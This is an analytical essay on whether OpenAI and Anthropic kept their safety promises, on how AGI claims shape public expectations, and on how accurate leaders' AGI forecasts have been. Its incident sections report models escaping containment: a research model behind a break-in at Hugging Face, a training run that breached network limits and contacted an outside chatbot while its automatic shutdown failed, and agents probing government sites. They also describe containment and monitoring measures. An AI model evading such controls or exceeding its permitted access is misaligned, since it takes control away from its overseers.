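The firmest promise in the essay was to release more powerful systems step by step, so that people and governments could adjust while the stakes were low. OpenAI has largely kept it. GPT-4 appeared a month later, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with many smaller releases in between. But people can only adjust to models they know about, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the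 July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It said only that independent review before training might be important "at some point". Outside testers now examine its most capable models before release, but this falls short of an audit because OpenAI still decides whether a model passes. Review before training remains internal. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject their advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

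OpenAI was just as tentative about computing power. It said the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how quickly they increase the computing power used to create new models. They have made no such agreement. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI has since proposed a different limit, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. OpenAI did not specify the thresholds. It has not broken a promise to limit computing power because it never made one, though many readers in 2023 probably thought it had.

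OpenAI has dropped its commitment to cap investors' profits. From 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI presented the cap as a safety measure, since a company that could earn without limit might be tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous. In October 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and received about 26% of the company.

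Suppose the capped investors were entitled to 100 in total. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first 100 and everything after that. With 26% of the shares, it gets more than it would have under the cap until the total reaches about 135, and less above that. If the total were 1,000, it would get 260 instead of 900. The Foundation can receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the public interest probably loses most if AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

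The essay also cited the charter's pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. OpenAI has not announced any such move. Amodei said in January that powerful AI could be one or two years away, within the two years the charter mentions, so the pledge could now apply. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and if it has already built AGI itself, as Brockman says, no rival got there first. Competition law is another obstacle. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

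OpenAI made its most measurable promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years. Within a year the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that it never received anything close to 20%. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue it has time. By Friar's figures, though, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity was only about 2% of its capacity two years later.

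### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, AI Now Institute co-director Sarah Myers West summarised the policy as a pledge to stop building its tools if Anthropic believed they had exceeded its ability to control them.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to do this alone. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy allows for a delay when Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promised to disclose more, including regular reports on risk.

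Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a developer with weaker safeguards could take Anthropic's place at the frontier. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to stop is most useful when rivals carry on, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for that situation.

In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic also loosened its security standard so that those protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. Eighteen months later, it gave the security of its weights as one of two main reasons for delaying a model.

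Anthropic did, however, invite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Faster progress gives safety work less time to keep up, so a binding promise to stop would matter more now than it did in 2023.

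### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in, in which its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gave a second reason. The company had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

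The company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement, so the pause did not delay that model for long.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed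 the model could not reach the live internet.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to replace the affected run with a new one. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but at first it stopped only the affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the wider decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted about six days instead of 11.

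OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 28 September 2026).

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, an "aspirational north star". This proposal is closer to the review before training that OpenAI suggested in 2023, except that OpenAI would still be reviewing itself.

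OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out general rules for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, and has its strongest models keep testing the barriers.
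- A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program has an off switch.
- Models used by staff can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring at that stage.
- Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure. If people disagree, the internal safety group decides.

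The 35-second stop fixes the clearest failure of September. OpenAI also says it will stop training a model or withhold it if the evidence of safety is insufficient, but OpenAI itself sets the standard and judges the evidence.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic slowed down without linking its decision to a particular incident. In September it gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described further steps:

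- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this experimental.
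- It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Its existing models remain available.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

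Nine months after Kaplan rejected unilateral commitments, Anthropic had slowed down unilaterally. The slowdown is compatible with his position because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, whereas the old policy would have taken away some of that choice.

### What the pauses cost and who could check them

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes about as much progress on well-specified tasks in six weeks as it made in 12 weeks a year earlier. But the delay covers only the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic can use the time and the computers to improve models it has already pretrained.

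In a forum discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether the pause was just the normal gap between two training runs. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the public statement as cover, someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed to the staff moves, which are harder to dismiss because skilled engineers are scarce and cannot do two jobs at once.

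The waiting period seems less disruptive. If Anthropic trained a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the time between models, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in early September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a model can serve paying customers, so OpenAI may have made up for part of this harm.

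Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a loss, though the price could have moved for other reasons. Shareholders may have thought that caution would reduce the risk of a disastrous incident or a harsh new law. The delay is a weaker costly signal if it makes the company more valuable.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their own reports on OpenAI's July break-in, but OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its pauses. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have employee-like access, so they may be able to see whether pretraining waits until January and whether the engineers have changed jobs. This helps the public only if the evaluators are free to report what they find. An auditor could check a pause at either company from records of what its data centres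 ran, but would need to know about all of the company's data centres.

### Is AGI talk marketing?

Critics explain the whole record more simply by saying that companies talk about AGI because it attracts money and attention, and drop their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. *AGI Hype*, a forum essay, argues that companies also have something to gain from steering lawmakers towards AGI and nothing obvious to lose. If AGI never arrives, rules written for it leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI, while lawmakers neglect copyright, transparency and concentrated power. Nobody knows which rules would suit the companies if AGI does arrive.

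The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI published its June plan on the day it filed to list its shares, and Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But these companies publish and raise money so often that some dates will coincide by chance, and Amodei's essay came too late to help sell the shares in the offering.

The lobbying record is more damaging. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI and signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws.

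The main reply is that the founders held these beliefs before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. If warning about danger helped sell AI, the largest technology companies would probably do it too, but their leaders have mostly played the danger down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

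Warnings also give lawmakers a reason to restrict the company that issues them. Some critics think companies issue warnings for this purpose, because strict rules can shut out smaller rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and of trying to capture the regulators.

The early statements are good evidence that the founders were once sincere, but weaker evidence that they still are, because someone can believe in a danger and also find that talking about it raises money. Altman needed to win over donors and researchers within months of his 2015 post.

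OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047 does not fit well with the policy argument in *AGI Hype*. The bill focused on catastrophic risks, so a company that wanted lawmakers to concentrate on those risks should have welcomed it. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it wanted to avoid binding rules on catastrophic risks as well as on other harms. It could still have been sincere about the danger, since a company that believes it is in a race may resist anything that slows it down.

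Anthropic's record is different. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after winning changes to the bill, and endorsed its successor, SB 53, in 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers such as Anthropic, so the company probably did not endorse it to shut out small rivals.

A company's actions can show whether it believes its own warnings only if a company that did not believe them would lose by acting the same way. Building data centres does not meet this condition, because ordinary demand for AI could justify it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to stop is also weak evidence, since a cynical company would have done the same, and so would a sincere one that thought AGI was coming anyway.

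If the embedded evaluators can confirm the staff moves, they are the best evidence so far that Anthropic means what it says about danger. A company concerned only with its image could have announced a delay and kept those engineers working on more capable models. Giving METR access to internal data also carried some risk, since Anthropic could not be sure what METR would report. OpenAI has done less that would be hard to explain as publicity or damage control, since its pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed it.

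Amodei's strategy makes the test harder to apply. He wants a "race to the top", in which safe practices help a company attract staff and customers, so that rivals have to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. If this works, safe practices also serve as marketing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety or commercial advantage was the original motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the delay came as the AI safety community was increasingly criticising the company, so Anthropic also had a reputation to repair.

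Even if a company is sincere, its precautions may not be good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

January could be a better test than November of whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because it could lose customers by delaying again if its security work is unfinished and a rival has just released a stronger model. The clearest test for OpenAI would be whether it gives someone outside the company the power to stop a training run, since a company that only wanted to look careful would keep that power.

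## How does a company's statement turn into a public expectation?

A statement about AGI can change what other people do whether or not the speaker is sincere. An investor may pay for a data centre because of it, and a rival may start a similar project. Once enough people act this way, even those who never believed the statement have to plan around it.

### From promise to requirement

Sociologists studied this process long before the AI boom. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that "promises are converted into requirements". The study examines a research project at the Dutch company Akzo, the growth of a field around membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Expectations shaped the work in all three cases.

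The process starts when somebody promises that a technology is possible and worth having. If others find this plausible, the promise becomes a shared agenda. Managers set aside money, researchers write proposals and suppliers plan for the demand. Eventually anyone who stays out has to explain why, which makes the agenda a requirement. The promise also protects the work, because nobody has to justify a project by its current results if people expect it to succeed later.

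A requirement can commit people to a goal without making their plans succeed, as happened with high-definition television. Japan and Europe each worked for years on their own systems, partly because each feared the other would set the world standard. Both backed largely analogue designs, which digital television then overtook.

Ten years after OpenAI made AGI its mission, Meta and Alibaba were announcing that they would build superintelligence. Even Microsoft's alternative to the race has "superintelligence" in its name. A large AI company can still disagree about the goal, but having no position on it would now be awkward.

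*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) brought this research together. A promise can attract investment, talent and legitimacy, all of which make it more likely to come true. A statement is called performative when people act on it and so help bring about the future it describes.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think promises matter most before a technology has proved its value, when its developers still need investors to keep paying. That describes AGI better than it describes today's AI services, which already earn billions. Promises can raise money for research, but the money doesn't guarantee that the technology will work. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, observes that early hype often far exceeds the eventual results.

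### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known performative statement in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for at least ten years. At that rate, chips would go from roughly 60 components in 1965 to 65,000 by 1975.

According to Mollick (2006) in *Establishing Moore's Law*, Moore's reasoning was mainly economic. Putting more components on a chip lowered the cost per component, until defects ruined so many chips that the cost rose again. Moore worked out the number of components that minimized this cost in each of several years, then extended the line on his five-point graph.

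Moore's Law became useful because chip manufacturers depend on other firms for materials and machines, and have to plan new processes years before they need them. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that these firms cannot fully see each other's plans, so they need a common target. An equipment maker that expects the next generation of chips in two years has good reason to have its machine ready at that time. If it finishes in one year, it may have no buyers, and if it takes four, it will miss the sale. Mody thinks even the heads of chip companies were largely locked into the pace, because they believed everyone else was.

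Intel had more influence than most companies over the target set by Moore's law. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry, since Intel could keep up with it only if other companies developed the right materials and equipment. They also established national and later international roadmaps that set the direction and pace of innovation. This helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, so Intel had a strong interest in a forecast that it was also helping to fulfil.

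But the forecast was less accurate than its reputation suggests. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to about two years. He also knew about products before they reached the market, which made his predictions look more impressive to outsiders. Mollick traces much of the law's fame to two 1977 magazine articles by Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph without explaining that Moore had plotted only the most complex chips. No such chips existed from 1965 to 1968, and including ordinary chips from those years would have made the trend look much less regular.

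Moore later said he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his prediction in 1975, but Lécuyer describes Moore's law as a tool Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Both accounts could be partly right if the prediction became a tool only gradually. The industry's roadmaps date from the 1990s, so they cannot explain the first decades of progress, but they could help explain why the pace then held for so long.

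The trend may instead have come mostly from the technology itself. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* points to falling costs in solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing, where nobody was following Moore's law. This is a good reason to doubt that belief alone drove progress in chips. But the comparison is imperfect, because some of those fields had their own targets. Geneticists, for example, spent years aiming for a $1,000 genome.

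AGI is a much worse target than a component count. A supplier that hears "AGI by 2030" does not know what to build, and nobody can say afterwards whether the industry hit the target. An order for chips or two gigawatts of power is far clearer. The part of an AGI plan that can make itself come true is therefore probably the spending, which can ensure that the computers exist but not that they produce AGI.

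### Who gets to describe the future?

Companies use roadmaps to coordinate with each other, but the public is more likely to encounter AGI as a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared picture of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing how the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power. Such a picture includes a view of how people ought to live and who should be in charge. Once institutions have repeated it for long enough, it can seem like the only possible future.

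Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this to two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The method is critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that asks what a text includes, what it leaves out and how its wording relates to the writer's position. Barkett read each essay separately and then compared them. Altman's has about 1,000 words and sounds certain, while Amodei's is some ten times longer and full of qualifications. Barkett looked for what they had in common despite this, and found four rhetorical moves:

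- Self-exemption: the writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous claims. Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets, then suggested that AI could double the human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalisation: the writer presents AGI as the place where history was already heading. Altman went from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", as if each led to the next.
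- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk and quickly returns to the benefits. Altman raised the loss of jobs, then pointed out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability: the writer describes a future that depends on companies like his own without discussing their commercial interests. Barkett finds nothing in either essay about revenue or obligations to investors.

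Barkett concludes that Altman and Amodei, rivals with good reasons to sound different, structured their essays the same way because their companies are in the same position. Both need public authority over a technology that few outsiders understand, and neither has been elected. This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. Amodei worked at OpenAI for years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he and Altman had heard many of the same arguments. Optimistic essays by company founders may also contain these moves whatever the company makes. Testing these explanations would require analysing similar essays by founders in other industries and by AI researchers with nothing to sell. Barkett acknowledges that the study has no comparable counterexample.

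The first move is also hard to tell apart from ordinary caution. Barkett tests whether a writer's caveats narrow the claims that follow, and finds that Amodei's opening caveats do not. But Amodei's later argument about the limits of intelligence does narrow his claims, so at least some of his caution passes the test. The third move describes Amodei's 2024 essay better than his more recent ones, because he has since asked his own industry to slow down, which gives risk a good deal of weight.

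Barkett studied how the essays work as texts but collected no evidence about their readers. An imaginary has to be widely shared, so the essays are best seen as attempts to create one.

### Why the promise survives disappointment

Ordinary hype tends to be short, because most people lose interest in a product once they find out what it can do. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the hype around AGI "deep hype". It lasts longer because it draws on nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. When a narrow technology such as insulin fails, the failure is obvious and its promoters have few other claims to make, whereas an AGI company that disappoints people on one point can shift their attention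 to another.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes a loop. Uncertainty leaves room for "sociotechnical fictions", which are pictures of a technology that does not exist yet but that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. These pictures attract venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in the hope of very large returns. Companies spend it on real products and data centres, which make the pictures more believable and bring in more money. Warnings that the technology might end humanity can also feed the loop, because they imply that it is powerful.

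Venture capital suits this loop because investors can fund AGI even if they think it will probably fail. If a company has a 5% chance of returning 100 times their money and otherwise returns nothing, the average return is five times what they put in. But someone who reads about the investment in the news could easily take it as a sign of confidence.

Belsunces Gonçalves makes a theoretical argument from selected statements by people in the industry, and does not measure how those statements affected investors or the public. Most of the uncertainties would exist even if nobody exploited them, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI "almost entirely speculative", a description that is harder to defend after GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics.

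It is also hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. A supporter could call the retreat from the term "AGI" after GPT-5, and its return within a year, a perfect example of deep hype, but a sceptic could reply that the models had improved in the meantime. A better test would be whether money keeps coming if the models stop improving.

### The path of "a few thousand days"

On 23 September 2024, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. The phrase covers a range of at least eight years, although it sounds precise. Counting from that date, 2,000 days ends in March 2030 and 5,000 days in June 2038.

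Such caveats can disappear first in news coverage, because a headline has more room for a number than for the words around it. Journalists also depend heavily on companies for stories about AI. The most direct measurement of this is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

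*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) similarly found that much of the coverage repeated companies' announcements. It cites an earlier study in which five specialist technology sites each published an average of 50 articles a day. A reporter working at that speed has little time to check a claim and good reason to use material from a public relations agency.

A small number of reporters also have a lot of influence. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four American and British outlets, in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles. This could work against the companies, since a specialist is harder to fool than a newcomer. None of these studies traced Altman's phrase from one newsroom to another, and even if a company supplies a third of the sources, its influence on what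 readers believe may be larger or smaller than that.

Investors also heard about OpenAI's plans. Nine days after the essay, OpenAI announced it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The press had reported on the funding talks weeks earlier, so the essay cannot have started them. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more at a valuation of $300 billion, in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. These investors could ask for sales figures and demonstrations that the public never saw, so they probably had little need for the essay.

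Rivals soon made similar predictions. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight. They may have reached these views on their own. But each announcement made the next one sound less strange, and a company that stayed silent risked appearing to have fallen behind.

The idea reached the White House in January 2025, when President Trump stood beside Altman to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Officials had their own reasons to like it, including jobs and competition with China.

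Stargate then gave OpenAI a public target to meet, and its suppliers and partners were planning around that target. By November 2025 OpenAI's announced computing commitments were nearly three times Stargate's total. This is close to what van Lente describes, except that the requirement fell most heavily on the company that made the promise. The order of events fits the theory, but it doesn't show that one sentence in Altman's essay caused any of them. OpenAI might well have built the same data centres if he had never published it.

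### How much should a company's word count?

A rational listener should ask how often a company would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years. A company that benefits from excitement about AGI would announce that it is coming soon with probability 0.9 if that were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were not. When the company makes the announcement, your belief should become:

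(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds, AGI arrives within five years in 20. The company says "soon" in 18 of those 20 worlds and in 48 of the other 80. It therefore says "soon" in 66 worlds and is right in only 18 of them, or 27%.

Now suppose the announcement comes from an independent source that would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if AGI were close but only 0.2 if it were not. You would hear "soon" in 18 worlds where AGI is close and 16 where it isn't, so your belief that it is close should rise to 53%. Both sources are equally likely to say "soon" when AGI is close, but the independent one is more informative because it raises fewer false alarms.

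How much five companies saying "soon" should change your belief depends on whether they reached their views separately, even though five seem much more convincing than one. If they did, each announcement would multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and all five would multiply them by about 7.6, taking your belief to 65.5%. If four companies are only repeating the first, they add nothing and your belief should still be 27%. Reading one company's claim in five newspapers likewise adds nothing to reading it once.

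| What you hear | What you should believe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One company says "soon" | 27% |
| Five companies that echo each other say "soon" | 27% |
| Five companies say "soon", and you wrongly treat them as independent | 65.5% (mistaken) |
| One independent source says "soon" | 53% |
| One company and one independent source say "soon" | 63% |
| One company says "not soon" | 6% |

In the last row of this example, the company stays quiet or says "not soon" in only two of the 20 worlds where AGI is close, and in 32 of the 80 where it is not. If the company does say "not soon", that should change your estimate a lot, because it is speaking against its own interest. For the same reason, Shane Legg's view that it was too early to declare AGI deserves more weight than a declaration from someone selling AI.

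Real companies are only partly independent of one another. Each can see its own unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to it, but they also use similar methods, hire from the same group of people and seek money from many of the same investors. The right answer for five companies is therefore between 27% and 65.5%, and probably closer to 27%.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 0.6, the assumed probability that a company would announce "soon" when that was false. If that probability were 0.3, a single announcement would raise your belief to 43%. Legal liability could make false announcements less likely, which is why a forecast in Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence than the same forecast in an interview.

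### Do people listen to the companies or watch the technology?

All of this assumes that people pay attention to what companies say, but they might instead form their expectations by using AI. Someone who has watched a model do a week of their work in an afternoon can see that AI is important without reading an essay about it. The reaction to GPT-5 supports this view, because many users judged the model by what it did, even though Altman had promised a great deal. Belsunces Gonçalves also accepts that ChatGPT's success made claims about AGI more believable.

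However, people can't learn from using a model when AI will match humans at nearly everything. They need a forecast for that, and the best-known forecasts come from the companies. People may well learn that AI is powerful by using it, but come to expect AGI within a few years because of what companies say.

Timing rarely shows whether people are responding to a company's statements or to its products, because companies tend to talk most when they have something new to show. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, 11 days before Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. If people expected more from AI that autumn, either the model or the essay could have been the reason. Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields has the same problem, since a major release includes both a new model and the company's claims about it.

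An experiment could better test whether companies' statements change public expectations. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. One would read a chief executive's forecast, one would spend an hour with a new model, one would do both, and one would do neither. Everyone would then say when they expect AGI. If companies' statements matter, people who only read the forecast should give earlier dates than those who did neither. The researchers should ask again a month later, because the effect of reading one forecast may not last.

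OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after a dispute with the country's privacy regulator, while Italian newspapers kept writing about AI. If experience with the technology drives expectations, expectations should have grown more slowly in Italy than in neighbouring countries during those weeks. This is only a rough test, because four weeks is short and some Italians got around the block.

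Companies influence expectations in one way that even a perfect experiment would miss. If promises of AGI help them raise money for better models, then people who judge AI only by what it can do are still responding, in part, to what the companies told their investors.

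## How accurate are the companies' dates, and do forecasters follow them?

Company leaders have usually named dates that were somewhat too early. Over the past 18 months, though, most independent forecasters made bigger mistakes in the other direction, expecting too little progress. Forecasters have not simply copied the companies' dates, but by late 2026 much of their best evidence came from inside the companies.

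### What has fallen due

The table gives statements by six company leaders. It scores only those whose deadline has passed or that have already come true.

| Who, where and when | Wording | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, blog, December 2011 | Human-level AGI has "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Around 2028 | Not due |
| Elon Musk, X, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
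| Sam Altman, blog, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed, though "may" allowed for that |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Joe Rogan's podcast, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", Meta and others will have AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Arguable |
| Dario Amodei, Wall Street Journal interview, January 2025 | It won't be "a whole bunch longer" than 2027 until AI is "better than humans at almost everything" | No date | Cannot be scored |
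| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | "three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry, roughly right for Anthropic |
| Amodei, same event | In 12 months AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed for the industry, though again he said "may" |
| Demis Hassabis, press briefing, March 2025 | "over the next five to 10 years" many of AGI's capabilities will start "coming to the fore" | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |
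| Altman, blog, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met |
| Zuckerberg, letter, July 2025 | Superintelligence "is now in sight" | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Altman, X, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman, same post | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Not due |
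| Musk, Davos, January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or in 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Amodei, essay, January 2026 | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | No firm date | Cannot be scored, because he added that it could be much further off |

Musk has the clearest miss. Weeks after his deadline passed he made nearly the same forecast again, a year later than before.

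Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends on whose code he meant. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marked it as missed. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Google said that AI generated about half of its code, so 90% was far too high for the industry as a whole. Amodei said the same month that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. But he had not limited the forecast to those companies in March, so marking it as missed seems fair.

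Zuckerberg's prediction of an AI mid-level engineer is harder to judge because he did not say which parts of the job the AI would do. By the end of 2025, coding agents could do many of the tasks that a manager would give a mid-level engineer, but engineers also work out what their colleagues actually need and take responsibility when something breaks.

Hassabis's dates for AGI have varied around 2030. In January 2025 he thought it was three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. In March he said five to ten years, but he was describing when capabilities would "start coming to the fore," which could happen long before anyone has AGI. In May, on stage with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, he chose "just after" 2030, while Brin chose just before. The January and March ranges meet at 2030, and nobody can time AGI to within a year or two, so these estimates are not clearly inconsistent.

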